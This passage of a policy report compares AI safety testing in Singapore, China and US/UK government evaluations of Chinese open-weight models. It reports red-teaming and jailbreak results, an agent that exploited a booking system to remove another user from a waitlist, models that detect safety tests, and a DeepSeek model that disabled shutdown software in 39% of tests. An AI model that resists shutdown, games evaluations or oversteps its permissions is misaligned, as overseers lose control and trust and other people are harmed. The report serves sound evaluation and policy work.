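One aim of the pilot was to guide Moonshot's development, but ten of the testers relied mainly on their own commercial platforms. The others used custom scripts and their existing testing libraries. The foundation also didn't require participants to use Moonshot in the pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, but it asked them to explain why if they chose another tool to test something Moonshot already covered.

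This is poor evidence about small firms, because specialists who sell their own testing software have little reason to use a free rival. The Straits Times reported during the consultation on the Starter Kit that IMDA intends Moonshot for application developers. The AI Verify Foundation has since integrated Moonshot with the kit, which should make it easier for newcomers to go from identifying a risk to testing for it. The integration shows that the foundation is still developing the software, but it is little evidence of how many companies run it.

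As with Inspect, activity in the public code would mostly show who works on Moonshot. It would be more useful to know how many application developers have run it without an outside tester, and what they changed afterwards. The foundation could start by publishing a summary of the reasons participants gave for choosing other tools. If most participants needed questions about their own documents, a tool for writing and checking such questions might help, but more benchmarks would not.

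### From pilot to sandbox

The sandbox opened on 7 July 2025 and is still running. It matches companies with testers and, despite its name, does not provide a sealed-off computer environment like the ones in Inspect. A company applies, meets suitable testers, negotiates with one of them and has about three months to complete the test and write a case study. The results stay private unless the company or the tester chooses to share them. Regulators may observe unless a participant refuses, and participants do not receive regulatory approval at the end.

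The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications in the sandbox, across 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories. The total seems to include the pilot's 17, because the foundation lists 13 new cases, which would mean 13 tests in the sandbox's first ten months. Three organisations from the pilot (Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software firm Fourtitude) appear again among the 13. Their return suggests that they found the first test worthwhile, but it also means that the programme has tested applications from at most 27 organisations.

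About half of the 33 organisations in the pilot, including testers, were based in Singapore. The others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. None came from mainland China. The sandbox has since added the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikorn. The Chinese company Tencent contributed a case study to Singapore's separate guidance on governing AI agents, but that does not show that Tencent had a product tested.

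The pilot report gives no headcounts, but many participants were clearly large, including the banks Standard Chartered and UOB, the drug company MSD and the operator of Changi Airport. Later participants included the property company City Developments and the engineering group ST Engineering. Five of the pilot's 17 deployers were software companies that sell to other businesses, such as Tookitaki, which makes anti-money-laundering tools. The sandbox also tested MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children emotional support, and an accounting application from Earlybird AI. The companies behind these two products are closer to the twelve-person firm in the earlier examples, but the programme's best-known users are large, and it hasn't yet been shown to work for a firm of twelve.

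IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for advice and introductions, but testers may charge for testing. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) suggests that some testers had worked for free and might now want paying customers. IMDA was then arranging to cover part of the fee for some companies, and was considering making it a condition that the testing take place in Singapore. A small firm in Jakarta could therefore get a free introduction but have to pay the full testing fee.

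Applicants also have to teach the foundation something new, for example by covering an industry or type of risk it hasn't tested. This rule suits a research programme better than a public service, because a shop's chatbot needs testing even if many like it have already been tested. IMDA seems to apply the rule generously, since the 2026 cases include several ordinary customer-service chatbots.

### Testing agents

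Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's work. The sandbox has added more of these, including Savos, a recruitment agent from the Singaporean company impress.ai. One part of Savos scores job applicants' résumés, and another interviews them by text without human supervision, deciding what to ask next.

The testing firm Asenion attacked the interviewer with hostile prompts, some spread over several turns of conversation. It counted any successful attack as a failure, so it stopped testing a type of risk as soon as one attack worked. If none worked, it kept testing until it was 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%.

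Asenion would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to reach that confidence for each type of risk. Stopping at the first successful attack saves money, but the firm doesn't learn how often attacks succeed or how many other kinds would work. It has to rerun the whole series after fixing the fault.

A system that passes can still have a considerable chance of failing. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the calculation is only as good as the attacks Asenion chose to try.

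To test for bias, Asenion used a library of 50,000 invented résumés and calculated *impact ratios*, which compare the pass rates of different groups. If the system passed 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women would be 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Asenion also made a second set of résumés that matched Singapore's population, because a test built around American applicants could miss unfair treatment of Singaporean applicants.

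According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, impress.ai spent about 100 hours on the project and Asenion about 120, with weekly meetings for four months. Much of the work came from the product's design, which let testers reach the interviewer only by logging in as a user, so the two companies had to write special code to connect the testing software. A firm that plans for testing when it designs its product could avoid much of this work.

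In October 2026 IMDA published a second Starter Kit, for agents, after consulting more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The logs could expose a case like one that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described. A user wanted a place in a gym class, and the user's agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

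### Accredited testers

A small firm that wants to hire a tester may not be able to tell a good one from a bad one. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system. A twelve-person firm could run those tests itself for free with Moonshot.

The foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme addresses this problem. The foundation assesses a testing firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity to deliver. It charges no fee, and accreditation lasts one year. In October 2026 it named the first five accredited firms, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had tested applications in the pilot, so the foundation already knew their work and has yet to show that it can judge unfamiliar applicants equally well.

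A testing firm's accreditation covers only particular kinds of testing, so a buyer has to check that it includes the tests they need. Accreditation also does not certify the product being tested. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that a test covers a defined set of risks at one point in time and may miss problems caused by other companies' systems or later updates.

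### Did products change?

Impress.ai has given the clearest account of a change. Its staff took training based on Asenion's materials, and its planning documents for new features now list the risks and how to reduce them. These changes to how the company works may last longer than a single repair would. The case study does not cover whether Savos failed any tests or which parts of it impress.ai altered.

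When the testing firm PRISM Eval tested Changi Airport's public chatbot, it planned to measure the chatbot once, let the airport make improvements and then measure it again. The published case study does not include scores from either measurement.

IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. Companies are more likely to volunteer if their failures stay private, and a small supplier could lose customers over a bad score. But without the results, IMDA and the foundation can't calculate how often testing led to a safer product. They could ask each pair, in confidence, whether the test led to a new filter, a delayed launch or no change, and publish only the totals.

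### How well does it suit small firms?

The case for Singapore's approach is that small firms lack testing expertise. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, quoted by the AI Verify Foundation, found it easy to run tests and compute numbers but hard to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results. Inspect and Moonshot help firms run tests and compute the numbers. A specialist who has already tested ten chatbots can help them choose tests and interpret the results, and examines the product the firm sells.

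Some small firms can afford this help, though it isn't cheap. At the $80 an hour assumed in the earlier examples, impress.ai's 100 hours would cost $8,000. A tester's 120 hours, at an assumed $150 an hour, would add $18,000. A firm might pay that once for an important product but could hardly pay it after every update. A narrow test can cost far less, as the hospital's 30 hours show.

The participants are also volunteers, and they benefit commercially from being tested. In *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance case studies* (2026), impress.ai advertised its participation and said that large customers increasingly expect such scrutiny. Companies that have such customers, or are confident in their product, are more likely to apply. A firm that has never thought about testing is probably less safe and won't appear in the case studies. The thirty cases show that outside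 testing is practical for various applications, but not how a typical small firm would fare.

The programme's focus on reliability is a weaker objection, because most application developers mainly need help with reliability. Some of the failures it looks for are also serious. A chatbot that gives a distressed child bad advice could do terrible harm without meeting this report's definition of severe risk. *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* (Galvez, 2026) presents the cases involving healthcare, children and recruitment as part of a wider move towards examining AI where companies use it.

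But testing the application cannot replace testing the model for dangerous abilities. PRISM Eval sent the airport's chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including violence and illegal activities. An AI judge scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to 4 for detailed harmful help, and counted 3 or more as a failure. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), there was no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, so the airport applied its own. A good result would mean that people can't easily get harmful help through the airport's website, but they could still try the underlying model elsewhere.

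The sandbox does not cover testing the underlying model on its own, so a company like Z.ai could not use it to decide whether its next model is safe to release. Singapore's AI safety institute does test models, including in joint exercises with other governments. The institute also contributed to the agent kit, which for application developers is the part of the programme most relevant to severe risk. An agent with access to a company's servers can do far more damage than a chatbot that answers questions, and the firm that gave it that access is best placed to test what it does there.

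## Do Chinese state standards and testing bodies make Chinese developers test for severe risks?

In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public generally has to test it first and report the results to the government. This requirement reaches far more developers than Singapore's voluntary testing, which covered 30 applications. But the compulsory tests mostly concern content, such as political statements, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They do not require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Chinese state bodies have also written a good deal about those dangers, but nearly all of it is voluntary or still in draft.

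### Filing and registration

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government departments issued in July 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If an application only calls a model that has already been through this process, its developer registers it with the regulator's local office instead. A live product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

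By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026), up from 796 and 481 at the end of February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*). These are not counts of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

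A twelve-person firm in Hangzhou that built a public chatbot on a filed model would probably need only the local registration. A firm with its own model must file the algorithm with the central CAC and the service with the provincial CAC, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Some local governments help companies with filing. Beijing offers one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

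The regulator also acts against products that break its rules. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign covered abuses of AI in general, so the figure does not show how many companies had skipped the filing.

### The questions and the pass marks

The pass marks come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published in February of that year, is the standard for the assessment in the Interim Measures, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard with the same pass marks, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China,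 *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists the standard as recommended, so it is not binding in itself. But the standard's stated purposes include supporting the filing process, and the 2024 document tells companies to submit an assessment report when they file. A company that wants a filing number therefore has little reason to invent another assessment method.

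The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including inciting separatism and promoting terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

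The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions and each of the others at least 20, so the first two groups account for three-quarters of the total of these minimums. The developer must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a model that refuses to discuss China at all will fail.

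Suppose a company draws the smallest permitted samples and gets these results, which are invented:

| What the company measures | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies free of all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% | 940, or 94%: pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288, or 96%: pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 18, or 6%: fail |

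The company fails because it has to meet every threshold. It would have passed with three fewer needless refusals. It also has to run the first test in two ways, once with people grading the replies and once with software, and reach 90% in both.

The 90% applies to the model's direct output, so a filter that deletes bad replies afterwards does not improve the score. This rule makes sense for a model that people may later download without the filter.

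This is a lot of work for a small team. Marking the 1,600 replies takes about 27 hours at a minute each. The standard also calls for manually checking at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. That takes another 67 hours at the same speed, and someone also has to write 3,000 questions.

Under the 2024 document, a company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment must sign the report. The signing requirement gives senior people a reason to read the results, but a company that writes its own test questions can make the test easy to pass.

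### Where severe risks fall through

The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that act against their operators' intentions. A careful developer might include a request for bomb-making instructions under terrorism, but the standard does not call for one, and the answer would barely affect the score. If 20 of a developer's 2,000 questions concerned danger to people's physical health, a model that answered all 20 dangerously and the rest perfectly would score about 99%.

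The tests also measure only a model's written answers to questions. They do not require a simulated attack or an uplift study, so a company could pass without learning anything about its model's hacking ability.

The 2024 document included a clause on severe risks. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people would use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document attached no test to this clause, and the 2025 standard omits the clause.

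DeepSeek's case shows that a filing can provide little assurance against this kind of risk. The company had completed its filing by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Yet one DeepSeek model complied with every request that CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. DeepSeek's China-hosted service may have extra filters, but the list of 31 risks would not have required the company to test for such requests.

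Passing a safety test may also be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use than it seems. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported in June 2026 that some models recognise a safety test and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised tests more often than any other model in that study, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

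### Is a compulsory content test worth having?

The best argument for the Chinese system is its reach. A Chinese company with a public chatbot cannot easily avoid the CAC, whereas no mainland company took part in Singapore's pilot and Inspect has no known Chinese users. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI companies, found that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary technical standards, gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

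A company that has followed the standard also has the beginnings of a safety team, with staff who write test questions, mark replies, retest after major updates and monitor the live service. It could add 200 requests for help with hacking to its tests in a few days. The government could make every company do so by adding hacking to the standard's list of 31 risks and giving it a separate pass mark, so that a company could not fail on hacking and still pass on its average score.

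The opposing view is that companies learn to pass the tests they are required to take. Engineers who spend time removing forbidden political statements have less time for other work, and managers may come to treat a filing number as proof that the product is safe. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, also doubted whether the government could enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

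The critics are right about the present test, but the Chinese government can already make companies test, which is a difficult part of getting them to test for severe risks. Adding questions to the present test would only improve refusals. Tests of dangerous abilities need specialists in biology or hacking, and many of the companies behind those 1,245 services probably have none.

### Frameworks, benchmarks and promises

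Several other Chinese initiatives deal with severe risks more directly:

| Initiative | Who runs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, a state standards committee | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Benchmark | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute | Voluntary |
| Safety commitments | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works with CAICT | Voluntary |
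| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of Chinese research institutions | No known power to require tests |
| Frontier risk framework and evaluations | Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute | Voluntary |
| Safety standard for agents | The government | Mandatory once finished; still in draft in September 2026 |

TC260 published its framework in 2024, revised it in 2025 and released a third edition on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes how the editions differ. The first covered risks inside AI systems and in their use. The second added principles for trustworthy AI and wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics. The third focuses on agents and robots, sorts risks into five levels and discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

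The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of large-scale automated cyberattacks and raises the question of whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the framework also recognises that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The framework lists threats to the state's ideology alongside these risks.

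An application developer would get the most from the appendix on agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is retired. A small firm could do all of this without a safety researcher. But China's foreign ministry described the framework's measures as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

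CAICT has run its benchmark since April 2024 and recruits companies through the industry alliance. *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks had been maintained and found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the 2026 round includes a test of how autonomously AI can write code. This could bear on severe risk, depending on what the code is for. The authorities have also begun to build another benchmark, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) says it targets problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are mainly reliability problems.

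DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw these as moving closer to the commitments of Western companies. A company that breaks its commitments risks some embarrassment only if outsiders can tell.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has done the most relevant testing. Its researchers assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages, and the newsletter Import AI found their concerns and results similar to those of Western laboratories. China therefore has people who can test for severe risks, but their report does not oblige Alibaba or Moonshot AI to test their next models before release.

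The rules for agents may change this. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The government is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. If that standard includes tests with pass marks, it could be the first to make Chinese developers measure a severe risk.

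### What the companies publish

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared the documents that four Chinese developers had released with their open-weight models. DeepSeek published a 12-page safety report with a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. Moonshot AI included a section on safety evaluations in its technical report on Kimi K2. *Beyond DeepSeek* noted detailed benchmark results but no safety tests for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

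Even in the two better cases, the developers published their reports after anyone could download the weights. Moonshot AI released its report two and a half weeks after the model. DeepSeek released its safety report later than its first technical report, which had itself followed the launch.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products. But Z.ai left much about GLM-5.2 unpublished, so being more transparent than those peers does not require much disclosure.

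In the broadest count, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including these four, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result that the researchers could match.

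The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, when models could do much less harm, and it appears to give a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. A count of flagship models since 2025 would be more informative. The 3.6% figure also covers only published tests, so it omits assessments that companies submit to the CAC but don't publish. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* goes too far in claiming that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish extensive documentation, since outsiders cannot see the private tests.

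But unpublished test results can't help a firm in Jakarta choose a model to build on. The CAC already makes companies display a filing number, and it could also make them put a link to the test results beside it, which would cost them very little.

### Hosted services and released weights

The filing rules cover services offered to the public. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programming interface "etc.", and it has a separate part on models that run on a phone or another device. It has no rules for a company that only publishes weights for others to download. The "etc." leaves some room to argue that such a company is a provider, but as written, the duties apply to those who offer a service.

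A company such as DeepSeek has usually done some testing before it publishes weights, because it also runs a public service in China. The standard does not require it to check what happens after a user fine-tunes the downloaded copy or removes its refusals. The filing rules also apply to a Chinese firm that builds its own public service on those weights, but not to a firm abroad that serves only foreign customers.

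In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that the Chinese government would soon turn against open weights. By July 2026, analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought a change might be close. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled exports, many of them AI technologies. The proposal is still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register exports of these technologies in advance.

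The proposal affects model weights more than hosted services. A state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) said foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website or programming interface. The same account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed the procedures for releasing models openly abroad. Six days is too short for much new safety testing, so the registration seems to be mainly a way to gather information.

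The threat of an export ban may have done more than the filing tests to make companies act on severe risks. The draft ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot AI had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

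They had other reasons as well. The security company CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers have to rent. A company that deliberately weakens a model's hacking ability has presumably measured that ability, which is more than the CAC's filing test requires. But without test scores from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of it Tencent and Moonshot AI removed, or whether a few days of fine-tuning would bring it back.

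## Can a government's test of a foreign open-weight model replace the developer's own?

Chinese developers seldom publish a safety test when they publish a model's weights, so foreign governments have begun to publish some of their own. Between September 2025 and September 2026 CAISI, the American centre, published six reports on eight Chinese models, including a joint report with UK AISI. These reports give more information about how well the models can hack than the developers do. But most of them came out about a month after the model did, and CAISI cannot retrain a model or recall its weights. A developer that tests before release can still fix the model or hold it back.

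### Six reports in a year

CAISI's first report, published on 30 September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in simulated hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents running on American frontier models. The absolute rates were also high. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that V3.1 agents sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 agents in none. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into dropping its refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models 8%.

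The December report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was much narrower. CAISI ran eight tests of ability and one of political censorship, and found a modest improvement over V3.1. For example, Kimi solved 56% of a set of real software problems, compared with 55% for V3.1. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese government talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI did not test whether a hidden instruction could take over the model, which a firm building an email assistant on it would need to know.

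On 1 May 2026 CAISI published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which again dealt mostly with ability. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and maths, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

The July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 covered more of what a buyer needs to know. Besides the hacking requests described earlier, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. It did worse on biology, answering more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

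CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. One test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a version of the software that contains it and builds the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

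UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so Kimi's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. A gap of two or three points between models in different reports may also not reflect a difference in ability, because GLM-5.2 itself scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report but 21% in CAISI's own report that month.

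In its report of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their own published test, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Japan's AI safety institute followed on 30 October with a test in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

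### What 200 points mean

CAISI combines each model's results into one score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, both in points, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. If a model has ability *A* and a task has difficulty *D*, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(A − D)/200)).

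Every 200 points of extra ability triple the odds of success, meaning the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of one to one. A model 200 points higher has odds of three to one, so it solves the task 75% of the time. The same 200 points would raise a 10% chance to 25%, and a 90% chance to about 96%. (CAISI's later reports describe 400 points as ten times the odds, which is the same scale with different rounding.)

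CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each with a margin of error just under 30. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI converts the gap between models from points to months by plotting the best American and Chinese scores against the models' release dates. V4 Pro scored about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

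A single score works well if the same tasks are hard for all models, but V4 Pro doesn't fit that pattern. It scored 96% or 97% on three sets of maths problems, within three points of GPT-5.5 on each, yet it solved only an estimated 32% of the hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, so the eight-month figure is an average of subjects where V4 Pro had nearly caught up and subjects where it was far behind. A bank worried about hackers should look at the separate results, and so should a company that wants a maths tutor.

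### Is eight months the right figure?

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI's estimate of the lag was six months longer, mostly because it used different tests. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%.

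CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. That rules out choosing tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but the set could still favour American models, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. Even so, CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen, and DeepSeek was free to report whichever benchmarks it liked.

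The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed the trend rather than the single figure. CAISI's chart showed Chinese models falling further behind, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. The article also said CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's next results fit the constant gap better. CAISI found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February.

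UK AISI's own July study found the same match with Opus 4.6 on 70 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. V4 Pro matched a model about five months older on those tasks but did worse in the simulated networks. UK AISI had not tuned its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3's lag in hacking at six to seven months.

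In a joint report of 20 November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that such estimates overstate the lag, and that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly hacking. Their main example is GLM-5.3, which an American developer found comparable to a model announced five months earlier, a gap only slightly shorter than six months. The estimates range from four to eight months depending on the task, and the figure for V4 Pro is at the top of that range.

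The lag also matters less to an attacker than it seems. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed American models to measure the most they could do, but the public versions have those filters on. An attacker is therefore choosing between a stronger model that may block the request and a slightly older one that runs on the attacker's own computer without a filter.

### Which dangers do the tests cover?

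No major Chinese developer has published tests of a frontier text model that cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the SemiAnalysis study reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. CAISI's reports cover cyberattacks fairly well but barely address biological weapons or loss of control.

CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave long, confident but wrong answers about a virus would therefore look worse than one that gave a short, accurate and far more dangerous reply. CAISI may have good reasons not to publish anything more precise, but a developer cannot decide on this evidence whether to release a model.

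None of the six reports appears to test whether an agent would resist its operators. Fangcun AI, a private group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for this in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned of an imminent shutdown. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so the rates in real use could differ. An application developer could still copy the instruction at no cost.

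CAISI's safeguard tests measure only how easily someone can get harmful help by writing prompts. CAISI did not test copies modified to remove their refusals, a change that the House committees say would cost a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3. The results are therefore a lower limit on how easy a model is to misuse.

Even if CAISI's tests were better than the developer's, they would not help much, because by the time CAISI downloads the weights, other people have too.

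### How many models, and how late?

CAISI has reported on eight notable Chinese open-weight models. There is no agreed list of such models, but other researchers have singled out at least five more from the same period. Meinhardt and colleagues compared the safety documents for Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as examples of leading Chinese models, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). By this rough count, CAISI has reported on eight of 13 models, or 62%. The true share is lower, because a longer list would add only models without a report. CAISI has scored others for its charts comparing 35 American and Chinese models, but it has not given them the same attention.

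CAISI's reports cover DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three of the nine leading Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis counted. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B appears in the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, but only in a chart about censorship, so a firm that builds on Alibaba's Qwen models gets almost no help from these reports.

The table gives the time from each model's launch to CAISI's report. For the first report, it counts from the launch of V3.1, the newest of the three DeepSeek models.

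| Model | Launch | Report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
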